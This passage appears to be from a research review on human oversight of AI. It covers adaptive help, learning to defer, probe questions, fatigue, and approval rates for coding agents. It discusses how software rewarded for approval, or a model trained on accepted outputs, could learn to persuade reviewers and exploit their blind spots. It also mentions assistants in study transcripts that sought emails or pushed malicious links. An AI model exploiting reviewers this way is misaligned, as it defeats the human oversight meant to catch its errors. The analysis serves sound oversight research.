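where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and *d* is the same for a later question on the same concept without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

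The software used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how well things go after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each question, it updates the estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × (best *Q* in the next state) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The learning rate α sets the size of each step, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The researchers set γ to 0 for immediate accuracy. Suppose the estimate in some state is 0.60 for showing a recommendation and 0.55 for showing nothing. The software then processes a case in which someone got a recommendation and answered wrongly, so *r* is 0. With α at 0.1, the new estimate for showing a recommendation is 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60), or 0.54. Showing nothing now has the higher estimate, so the policy for this state changes to showing nothing.

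For learning, they set γ to 0.99. If the later answer is right and the best estimate in the next state is 0.70, the same estimate of 0.60 rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.693 − 0.60), or about 0.71. An action can therefore gain credit for leading to a better state.

The software learned from data the researchers had already collected by giving 142 participants randomly chosen help on 24 questions each. They ran the updates over these data 200 times with shrinking steps. The data contain about 3,400 decisions for 256 combinations of state and action, or about 13 per combination, and only about seven when the AI was wrong. Fine distinctions between similar states are therefore mostly noise, though a pattern that recurs across many states can still be real.

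### Better accuracy, but little gain in learning

The researchers tested the learned policies on new participants, 316 in one experiment and 964 in another. The table compares the policy trained for immediate accuracy with the usual design, which always shows a recommendation and an explanation.

| Experiment and need for cognition | Accuracy policy | Usual design | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, high | 75% | 67% | 71% |
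| First, low | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Second, high | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Second, low | 77% | 67% | 73% |

The accuracy policy was significantly better than the usual design in all four groups. In the larger experiment, it also did better than random help and than explanations alone. Only two groups significantly outperformed the AI, people with a high need for cognition in the first experiment and people with a low need for cognition in the second.

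Personal traits explain little of these gains. The accuracy policies for people with a high and a low need for cognition did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.10). Both mainly showed recommendations when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. This was possible because the state included whether the AI was right, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

The first experiment's results allow a rough estimate of how much this knowledge helped. People with a high need for cognition were right 59% of the time without AI, while participants who saw a wrong recommendation with its explanation were right only about 37% of the time, a difference of 22 points. The AI was wrong on 28.6% of the questions, so hiding its advice on those would add 0.286 × 22, or 6.3 points, which is most of the 8-point gain for this group.

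A real system would have to estimate which of its recommendations are wrong. Suppose it hides 60% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones. People who see a right recommendation answer correctly about 79% of the time, so hiding one lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The overall gain in accuracy would then be 0.286 × 0.6 × 22 − 0.714 × 0.2 × 20, or just under 1 percentage point.

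The comparison in which people with the accuracy policy outperformed the AI alone was also uneven, because the policy used information about when the AI was wrong and the AI did not. There were only two sets of exercises to choose from, so an AI with that information could have recommended the other set whenever it was wrong and been right every time. In most real tasks, knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one, and hiding advice makes more sense. Deferral, a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, also relies on an estimate of whether the AI is wrong.

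The policy trained for learning had weaker results. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition later scored 66% without help after using it, compared with 56% after the accuracy policy and 64% after the usual design. The difference between 66% and 64% was not significant. In the second, larger experiment, the learning policy had no significant advantage. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this is because too few known types of help promote learning, and because the second experiment gave people less practice.

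In the larger experiment, explanations alone helped people with a low need for cognition learn more than the usual design did, but also increased their overreliance on the AI. They scored 66% on the later test, compared with 58% under the usual design. When the AI was wrong, they chose the wrong exercises 76% of the time, compared with 59%. They may have thought about the explanations and found them convincing. An employer who uses explanations alone to maintain reviewers' skills could therefore end up with reviewers who catch fewer errors.

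### Learning about each person during the task

Both of these projects needed data from earlier participants. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the person and learns as she works. For each new question, one version finds the most similar questions she has already answered and compares her error rates with each type of help. Suppose she made one mistake on five similar questions when she saw a model's answer, and three on five when she didn't. Her estimated error rates are 20% and 60%, so Modiste will tend to show her the model's answer. It also makes some allowance for types of help it has rarely tried.

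Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 online workers. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with several other people's answers. On the last ten pictures, the version of Modiste used in this task led to significantly fewer errors than any other approach, including a single policy learned from ten earlier participants.

However, this task tested adaptation to the picture more than adaptation to the person. The researchers deliberately made the model unreliable for some animals and the other people's answers unreliable for others, so nearly everyone needed the same rule, such as using the model for cats and the other people's answers for frogs. Modiste may have beaten the shared policy only because data from ten participants were not enough to find that rule. Each approach was also tested with only five people.

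The other 50 workers answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, subjects in which people's knowledge actually varies. They could work alone or with answers from an early OpenAI language model. People did better with Modiste than when working alone, but on average no better than when they always saw the model's answer. Modiste did learn to let some people who were good at mathematics answer the mathematics questions alone. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these questions, so hiding its answers would help even less.

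In all three projects, adapting help to the case at hand has better support than adapting it to the person.

### From online tasks to real staff

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers and mostly lay participants. Modiste showed people after every question whether they had been right, and it needed the same feedback to learn. But a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and a bail judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done. Probes avoid part of this problem because they need only a few cases with known answers. A hospital could use old cases whose diagnoses are now certain, which would also avoid giving wrong advice about a current patient.

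Buçinca and colleagues expect their results to apply to experts because earlier studies found that experts and lay people use AI in similar ways. This is plausible for overreliance in general, but in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better than novices did. A policy learned from online workers might therefore hide advice that experts could use safely.

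Labelling staff raises a different problem, because an employer could use a record of who overrelies, or who dislikes hard thinking, to decide promotions or dismissals. Buçinca and colleagues warn of discrimination and argue that workers should decide which of their traits the software may track. They also want users, not managers, to set its goals. But an employer who is legally responsible for catching errors can hardly let reviewers opt out of all measurement. A reasonable compromise would be to let the software use the probe results to adjust help, while keeping individual results out of personnel files. The label should also expire, since overreliance can change from task to task and day to day.

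In the second alien study, overreliers lost 0.06 points per puzzle when they got the policy meant for other people, while other people had no measurable loss when they got the overreliers' policy. If this holds elsewhere, software that is unsure whether a reviewer overrelies should treat her as an overrelier.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise probes. Swaroop and colleagues did not tell participants which puzzles were probes, but they note that doctors will know if a patient is fake. Suppose a reviewer recognises half of the probes and catches all of those, but catches only 40% of the errors she thinks are real. Her measured catch rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%, or 70%, well above the 40% she catches in real work. Easy probes best separate overreliers from others, but they are probably also the easiest to recognise.

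Frequent probes can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If an AI is normally wrong on 2% of cases and the employer plants enough errors to raise that to 10%, reviewers will see a less reliable AI and may check it more carefully. Using few probes avoids this but gives a poor estimate of how often each reviewer catches errors. For example, a reviewer who catches only half of planted errors has a 25% chance of catching two in a row.

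### When the system under review adapts to its reviewer

A more serious objection is that the adapting software could be trained toward the wrong goal. In all these experiments, it was rewarded when people were right. A company might instead reward it when reviewers approve the AI's output, because approvals are easy to count and correct answers are often unknown. The software would then learn how to get each reviewer's approval, even if nobody intended this.

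The exercise experiments show how easily this could happen. When the AI was wrong, people with a low need for cognition went along with it 76% of the time if they always saw explanations alone, and 59% if they always saw a recommendation as well. Software rewarded for correct answers learned to withhold help from them in such cases. Software with the same formula, states and actions, but with *r* defined to reward agreement, would probably learn to show them the explanation alone.

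The risk is greater if the AI can write its own arguments. Experiments published in 2025 found that conversations with language models can change people's political opinions. In some, models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders, including when the models argued for false answers. Results differed on how much it helps to give a model personal information about its listener. The experiments did not test reviewers checking a model's work, who may be more sceptical than the participants but also have less time for each case.

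Language models can adapt their help to a description of a reviewer's weaknesses. In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, Yang and Ma (2026) gave four models profiles of a user's strong and weak subjects and instructed them to add warnings and admit uncertainty where the user was weak. With a language technology specialist's profile, the models added this help on 1 of 30 computing questions and 27 of 30 humanities questions. With a literature professor's profile, they added it on all 30 computing questions and none of the humanities questions.

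Yang and Ma intend this to protect users, and warning people about subjects they cannot judge is sensible. Their pilot had no human participants, so it does not show whether the warnings work. The same profile also gives a model information about where a user is least likely to notice an error. If later training rewarded the model for approval, it could become less cautious in those subjects.

One safeguard is to keep the adapting software separate from the AI under review. Buçinca and colleagues used one component to supply recommendations and explanations, and another to choose which of them to show. The first component needs no information about the reviewer. But the safeguard fails if the developer later trains the recommending AI on records of which outputs reviewers accepted, since it could then learn what persuades them without access to a profile. To prevent this, the developer would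 have to keep those records out of training or, where possible, replace them with records of which outputs were correct.

A fixed menu of actions also limits the harm the software can do. If it can only choose between four displays, it can't invent a flattering argument or hint that the reviewer's manager is waiting. But the displays can still differ in how persuasive they are, as explanations alone did. In the exercise experiments, the researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. If a language model wrote them, the menu would restrict when the reviewer sees an explanation but not its content.

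Inspection before use works best when the policy is small and finished. The policy that Buçinca and colleagues learned is a table with 64 rows, which a person can read in an afternoon, checking for rows where the software shows more persuasive help when the AI is wrong. Their own inspection unexpectedly found that, for people with a low need for cognition, the policy often put the AI's advice behind a button when the AI was wrong. These people clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so for them the button was nearly the same as no advice.

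Modiste cannot offer this, because its policy for a new reviewer does not exist until she starts work. The same is true of a language model that adapts its presentation during a conversation, which Buçinca and colleagues mention as a possible alternative to reinforcement learning. An employer who uses such a system would have to monitor it while it runs. The employer could switch the adaptation off for a random share of each reviewer's cases and plant errors both in those cases and in the rest. If she approves more of the AI's output with the adaptation on but catches fewer of the planted errors, the adaptation is probably raising her approval rate without giving her better grounds to approve.

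## Deciding case by case whether the AI or a particular reviewer should decide

With deferral, the AI decides some cases itself and sends the rest to a person, whereas software that adapts its help leaves every decision to the reviewer. The simplest deferral rule sends a person every case where the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, regardless of which reviewer will receive it.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, illustrate the problem with an AI that detects skin cancer but does poorly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor does even worse on these, the AI should decide them even when it is uncertain. They proposed learning to defer, in which a system learns from a person's past decisions as well as from the right answers, and passes a case to the person when it predicts they will do better. They showed that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty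 for every case passed on, is a special case that gives the same result only if the person's expected error is the same on every case.

### The loss function

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, expressed the goal as a loss, a number that training should make as small as possible:

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) × 1(*r*(*x*) = 1)]

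- *x* is the information the AI has about a case, and *y* is the right answer
- *h*(*x*) is the AI's answer, and *m* is the person's
- *r*(*x*) is 0 if the AI decides the case and 1 if the system defers
- 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false
- E is the average over all cases

The loss is the error rate of the AI and the person together, because each case counts only the mistake of whoever decided it. It is smallest if the system defers whenever

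P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*).

The left side is the probability that the person is right on a case like this, and the right side is the probability that the AI's best answer is right. If the AI's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the doctor is right on 85% of such cases, deferring to the doctor cuts the expected error from 0.30 to 0.15. An employer who wants to save the doctor's time can add a penalty for each deferred case.

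An AI can't learn from this loss directly. Training makes small adjustments, and most small adjustments leave the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat deferral as one more possible answer. The AI divides 100% among all the answers, including "defer", and the training loss for each case is

−log(share given to the right answer) − 1(*m* = *y*) × log(share given to "defer").

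The second term rewards deferral only on cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this loss leads to the same rule as before. Suppose the AI's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance. The best shares are then 0.6/1.8, or 33%, for that answer and 0.8/1.8, or 44%, for deferral, so the system defers.

A simpler method would train the AI alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare it with the AI's. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the AI is too simple to learn all the cases. In their example, an expert makes no mistakes on the larger of two groups of cases. An AI trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each, while one trained together with the deferral rule learns the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert.

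### A rule fitted to the average reviewer

Everything so far assumes one reviewer. Suppose two reviewers take turns on duty. One is right on 90% of cases and the other on 55%, whether the case is easy, medium or hard. Out of every 100 cases, 60 are easy, 20 are medium and 20 are hard. The AI is right on 95% of the easy cases, 80% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones.

The two reviewers are right 72.5% of the time on average, so a rule fitted to that average sends a reviewer only the hard cases. This is wrong for both of them, because the strong reviewer should also get the medium cases and the weak one should get no cases at all.

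| Correct decisions per 100 cases | Strong reviewer on duty | Weak reviewer on duty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Rule fitted to the average reviewer | 91 | 84 | 87.5 |
| Rule fitted to the person on duty | 93 | 85 | 89 |

With the weak reviewer on duty, the average rule does worse than having no reviewer.

In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) simulated three reviewers who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. On one group of cases, the AI could only guess between two answers. A rule fitted to the average reviewer passed too many cases to the worst reviewer and too few to the best.

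Average accuracy is even more misleading when reviewers have different specialties. Suppose one reviewer is right on 95% of chest scans and 55% of bone scans, and her colleague has the reverse pattern. Their average accuracy is 75% on each kind of scan, so an AI that is right on 80% of both would never defer if it relied on these averages. If both reviewers are available, sending each the scans she specializes in would raise accuracy to 95%.

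### Reviewers the system has never seen

Early systems needed retraining whenever a new doctor joined the staff. Tailor and colleagues avoid this by giving the system a small set of the new reviewer's decisions with the correct answers. A neural network summarizes her abilities from this set, and the deferral rule uses the summary along with the case. One version gives more weight to her decisions on cases like the current one, so it can defer to a generally poor reviewer on the few things she does well. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could supply the examples by diagnosing a few old cases before her shift.

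In their tests, the sets held 50 to 140 decisions. The method's advantage over the average rule shrank as the reviewers became more alike. Without any examples, the system decided nearly 99% of cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe. It may be safe for accuracy, but a hospital that relies on people to catch the AI's errors would have almost no oversight whenever an unknown reviewer was on duty.

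Later methods need less data. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, use as few as 20 decisions per reviewer to predict which of thousands of other cases that reviewer would get right, then train the deferral rule on those predictions. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses no trained deferral rule. Its method identifies the plausible answers for each case and passes ambiguous cases to the most suitable reviewer, with up to 91.3% fewer reviewer decisions than trained methods.

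Twenty decisions were enough partly because Ramgolam and colleagues' reviewers were artificial. Each was always right in eight of ten categories and always wrong in the other two, so one example per category would show exactly where a reviewer was reliable. Real reviewers are harder to tell apart. Someone who is right 80% of the time in a category has a 64% chance of getting two examples right, but someone who is right 60% of the time still has a 36% chance. Even with 50 decisions spread evenly over ten categories, the estimate of accuracy in each category has a standard error of about 18 percentage points for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time.

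### Passing on the cases where the AI is unsure

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested deferral with real people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini language model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The questions covered general and scientific knowledge, long documents and deception. For the deception questions, people read a transcript and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. About 420 online workers answered without help from the study's AI.

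On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which could easily be chance. The workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect deferral would have reached only about 78%.

The rules relied on the AI's confidence, which the researchers had calibrated to match its accuracy. But calibrated confidence doesn't always help identify which answers are wrong. The AI was right on 77% of the deception questions, so if it had reported 77% confidence on every one, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would have been useless for choosing which questions to pass to a reviewer. Its actual confidence was almost as uninformative. Given one right and one wrong answer to deception questions, the AI was more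 confident in the right one only about half the time.

Xu and colleagues also helped workers on the questions where the AI was least confident by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such questions in the test set, this raised the workers' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%.

| Workers' accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
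|---|---|---|
| Without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) | 5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The gain was significant only where the AI was right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, since workers adopted one of the suggestions 61% of the time even when the AI's main answer was wrong. Overreliance is probably part of the explanation, but seeing the wrong answers did not lower workers' accuracy. Many of the questions the AI got wrong may also have been too hard for the workers, who answered only 19.3% of them correctly without help. The gains where the AI was right and where it was wrong differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 7, so this difference is uncertain.

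### What this means for overseeing capable models

Deferral limits the catch rate in two ways:

catch rate = share of errors passed on × share of those that the reviewer corrects.

In this experiment, the 122 low-confidence questions contained 76 of the AI's roughly 296 errors, or 26%. Workers who saw the AI's answers were right on 24.6% of those 76. If they had decided all 122 questions, they would have corrected about 19 wrong answers, or about 6% of all the AI's errors, and changed about 18 right answers to wrong ones.

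Passing cases to a reviewer is less likely to improve results when the AI is more capable, because the AI's remaining errors are more likely to be ones that people also make. The reviewer must be more accurate than the AI on the cases she receives. If the AI is right on 80% of those cases, a reviewer who is right on 75% makes the overall result worse, even though she corrects some errors. And if the AI passes on only the cases where its confidence is low, no reviewer sees the errors it makes confidently.

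Xu and colleagues tested laypeople and one small model, and specialists might do far better on the scientific questions. People and the AI also made different mistakes on some deception tasks. In one set of transcripts, people noticed an assistant trying to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Using the type of threat to decide which cases to pass on might therefore work where using confidence fails. The researchers found this pattern by reading the errors afterwards, so it still needs to be tested on new transcripts.

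Splitting up the work can leave important questions unasked. In another condition, the AI broke each question into parts and asked people only about the parts it was unsure of. When given a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, it produced ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The final answer was wrong on all 17 low-confidence deception questions in the test set.

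### Workload

The loss function treats a reviewer's accuracy as fixed, but the deferral rule determines how many cases she reviews, which could affect her accuracy. In the example with two reviewers, fitting the rule to the strong reviewer raised her load from 20 to 40 cases per 100.

Suppose a shift includes 40 medium and 40 hard cases, and a reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% after her first 40 cases. If she takes all 80, she gets 36 of the first 40 right and 28 of the rest, for a total of 64. If the AI keeps the medium cases, she gets 36 of the hard ones right and the AI gets 32 of the medium ones right, for a total of 68. A rule that assigns each case separately cannot produce this plan, because giving her a medium case now makes her less accurate on a hard case later.

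Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that plans ahead when assigning cases. It counts the cases it has passed to the reviewer and uses reinforcement learning to choose who decides the next one, within a limit on the reviewer's total share. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods whatever share of cases the AI kept.

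But these reviewers were simulated with formulas. Their accuracy rose briefly, then fell along an S-shaped curve and did not recover until the next session. In one collection, it fell from a peak of 80–100% toward 40–50%. The reviewers were equally accurate on easy and hard images, and even the unfamiliar reviewers in the tests followed the same type of curve. Real fatigue is less regular. The sleepy students, for example, checked an aid's diagnoses more carefully at night. A system that assumes the wrong curve could withhold cases from someone who is still working well.

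### A lopsided mix of cases

Deferral also changes which cases a reviewer sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class.

In an experiment on how a lopsided mix of categories affects people, 226 online participants sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some saw equal numbers of each, while for others 90% of the images were of one type. Participants recognised 72% of smooth galaxies in the balanced mix, 62% when most galaxies were smooth and 79% when few were. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced mix and about 65% with either lopsided mix.

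These participants did worse on the common type, which is surprising because earlier research on visual search found that people miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, those who switched answers after a longer run were more often wrong. The analysis was exploratory, and participants got no feedback. Telling reviewers what mix to expect may solve much of the problem.

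Until then, a test on a balanced set of old cases could overstate how well a reviewer will do on deferred ones. If she scores 75% on the test and the AI is right on 70% of the deferred cases, the system will defer to her. But if the lopsided mix of those cases lowers her accuracy to 65%, the AI should have decided them.

Showing a reviewer the AI's answer on a case deferred to her can also change her accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues cite *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) as evidence that people's judgements then move toward the AI's. They also cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people who received deferred cases felt more capable and more satisfied than people who received random ones.

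### Keeping skills and records up to date

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to people who see only hard cases for months. Hard cases could keep a reviewer in practice, especially if she later learns the right answers. But she might also lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like, which she needs to recognise an unusual one. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy stayed level over the 150 images, but that was a single session.

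Reviewers' error rates also change as they learn, age or move to new work. Tailor and colleagues left such changes to future research, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses them. A deferral rule can make these changes harder to notice. If the system stops sending a reviewer bone scans because she once did badly on them, it collects no evidence of whether she has improved. Similarly, a bail judge who may no longer override an algorithm adds nothing more to her record of overrides.

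An employer could address both problems by also sending each reviewer a random sample of the cases the AI would normally decide alone. The sample would give her practice on ordinary cases and some chance of finding errors the AI made confidently. But, as with the chest X-rays, ordinary cases would contain too few AI errors to measure her catch rate, so the employer would still need probe questions.

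## AI agents at work: how new and experienced users supervise them

A deferral rule determines who handles each case, but an AI agent takes many small steps toward a single result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the user gives about four instructions. Each leads to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

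A radiologist can compare an AI's recommendation with the scan in front of her, but someone supervising an agent must also judge actions that may leave no trace in the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without any sign of it in the resulting code.

Permission prompts put the user in the loop, because the agent must ask before it acts. Automatic approval puts her on the loop, which means she can watch the agent and interrupt it. She can also read the code or a log of the agent's actions afterwards. She can prevent an unwanted deletion by refusing permission, but an interruption may come too late, and a log can only help her repair the damage.

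Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't show how carefully users review the prompts. If 3% of the requested actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer rejects those and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% of actions at random has the same approval rate but catches only about 3% of the harmful ones.

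### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by experience, measured as the number of sessions they had completed. All had signed up after 19 September 2025. A session counts as fully auto-approved if the agent ran without any manual approval. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops for any reason, and the interruption rate is the share of turns that the user cut short.

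| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns interrupted by the user | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. A less favourable explanation is that they have grown complacent and stopped checking. They interrupt the agent more often, which seems to count against complacency, but there are several other explanations for the increase.

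Experienced users may interrupt more turns simply because they give the agent longer tasks. If their turns contain twice as many actions and they are just as likely to interrupt at any given action, the share of interrupted turns rises from 5% to almost 10%. A rate per action would therefore be a better measure of vigilance. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

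Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than errors. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The averages may also combine two kinds of user. Suppose 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically and interrupt only 3% of turns, while the other 60% interrupt 13%. The average is then 9%, three times the rate of the users who approve everything automatically. Also, anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, so comparing new and experienced users does not show how any one person changed.

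To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's harmful actions users stopped in time, how many they found later and how often they interrupted harmless work. They could plant errors and follow the same users as they gain experience, randomly assigning them to permission prompts or automatic approval. As users approve more actions automatically, the share of planted errors they catch should hold steady or rise if they are moving to effective monitoring, and fall if they are growing complacent.

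### Catching dangerous actions

In a later experiment, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command, though only in permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

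The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic also used the results to argue for its own automatic review, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Even so, 13.6% is low enough to suggest that some users lose little protection when they turn prompts off. The experiment did not test whether these users catch more by watching the agent.

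People caught far more in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised 18 simulated actions involving tasks such as email and purchases, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that participants who had to approve every action caught about 60% of these seven. Frequent overreach may have kept them alert, whereas Anthropic's testers had only one dangerous command to find.

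Another group could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, telling the agent to allow them, forbid them or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved about 54% of the overreaching actions by hand, and another 6% ran automatically. Cutting the number of prompts therefore doesn't necessarily make people answer the remaining ones more carefully.

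The type of approval request may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of requests for single actions. Some of the gap may arise because people often want to change a plan even when it is safe. Developers may also find it easier to judge whether a plan fits their aims than whether a command is dangerous.

### What independent studies add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Most of this supervision therefore took place after the agent had stopped, so counting only interruptions would miss it.

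When the agent wrote over 99% of the code that users saved to their projects, users kept 65% of the lines it produced, compared with 56% when users and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found that code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. This suggests less scrutiny, although the two kinds of session may have involved different projects.

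Developers also differ greatly in how much autonomy they give an agent. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. Much of the rest may be measurement error or individual developers' habits for particular activities.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what the agent did.

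The survey showed no sign that people who give agents more freedom make up for it with other checks. They tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, and did not use more safeguards. This is only weak evidence against the favourable reading of Anthropic's data, because the survey relied on self-reports and giving agents more autonomy is not the same as having more experience with them.

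*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners, in which 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. But 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2% interrupt or redirect agents. The same person may therefore click through routine requests and still pay attention to those that look risky.

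Expertise in the subject has clearer benefits than experience with the tool. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, when a session ran into trouble, users who seemed to be experts at the task still reached verifiable success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. However, Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected it, which could account for some of the link between expertise and success. A session could also count as a success even if it contained an error that nobody noticed.

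### Three months of reading an AI's conversations

Users have a reason to look at what a coding agent produces because they want the result. Reviewing logs for other people's benefit can be much less rewarding. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, published in October 2026, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors were to give feedback on at least five of its conversations a week.

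The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- a page for discussing conversations with other tutors
- comments on the tutors' feedback
- messages to students
- a one-time update to the AI's instructions based on the tutors' feedback

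Tutors most valued the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the discussion page, which gave them a sense of community. Ratings of mastery, meaning how capable and informed they felt, rose for seven of the eight and stayed the same for the other. But all except one rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower, and ratings of how tolerable the work was fell slightly. Tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered.

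These results cover only about three weeks with the new interface, with no comparison group, and the end of term may have made the work feel harder. The study measured how tutors experienced the job, not how many of the AI's errors they found. Tutors could even find fewer errors with the filter if the dull conversations they no longer read contain some.

Tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had judged something to be a problem in one chat but not a problem in another. An interface can reveal such inconsistencies, but someone responsible for the course has to decide how the AI should behave.

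### Whether overseeing an agent erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the lack of practice and the approval fatigue described earlier wear down the abilities that oversight requires, which is a deeper problem than boredom. If developers train later versions of an agent on hasty approvals, those versions may learn to produce plans that are easier to skim and accept, which weakens oversight further.

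They cite three main kinds of evidence for the loss of skill. An observational study at several medical centres suggested that endoscopists may lose skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. There is also early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. The third kind comes from interviews with experienced developers, who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

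The colonoscopy study comes closest to testing lasting skill loss, but it was observational and can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Reduced brain connectivity during an assisted task may only mean that people were doing less of the work. The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but not that they once checked more carefully or can no longer do so. Most of this evidence concerns using AI rather than overseeing it, though users of agents usually do both.

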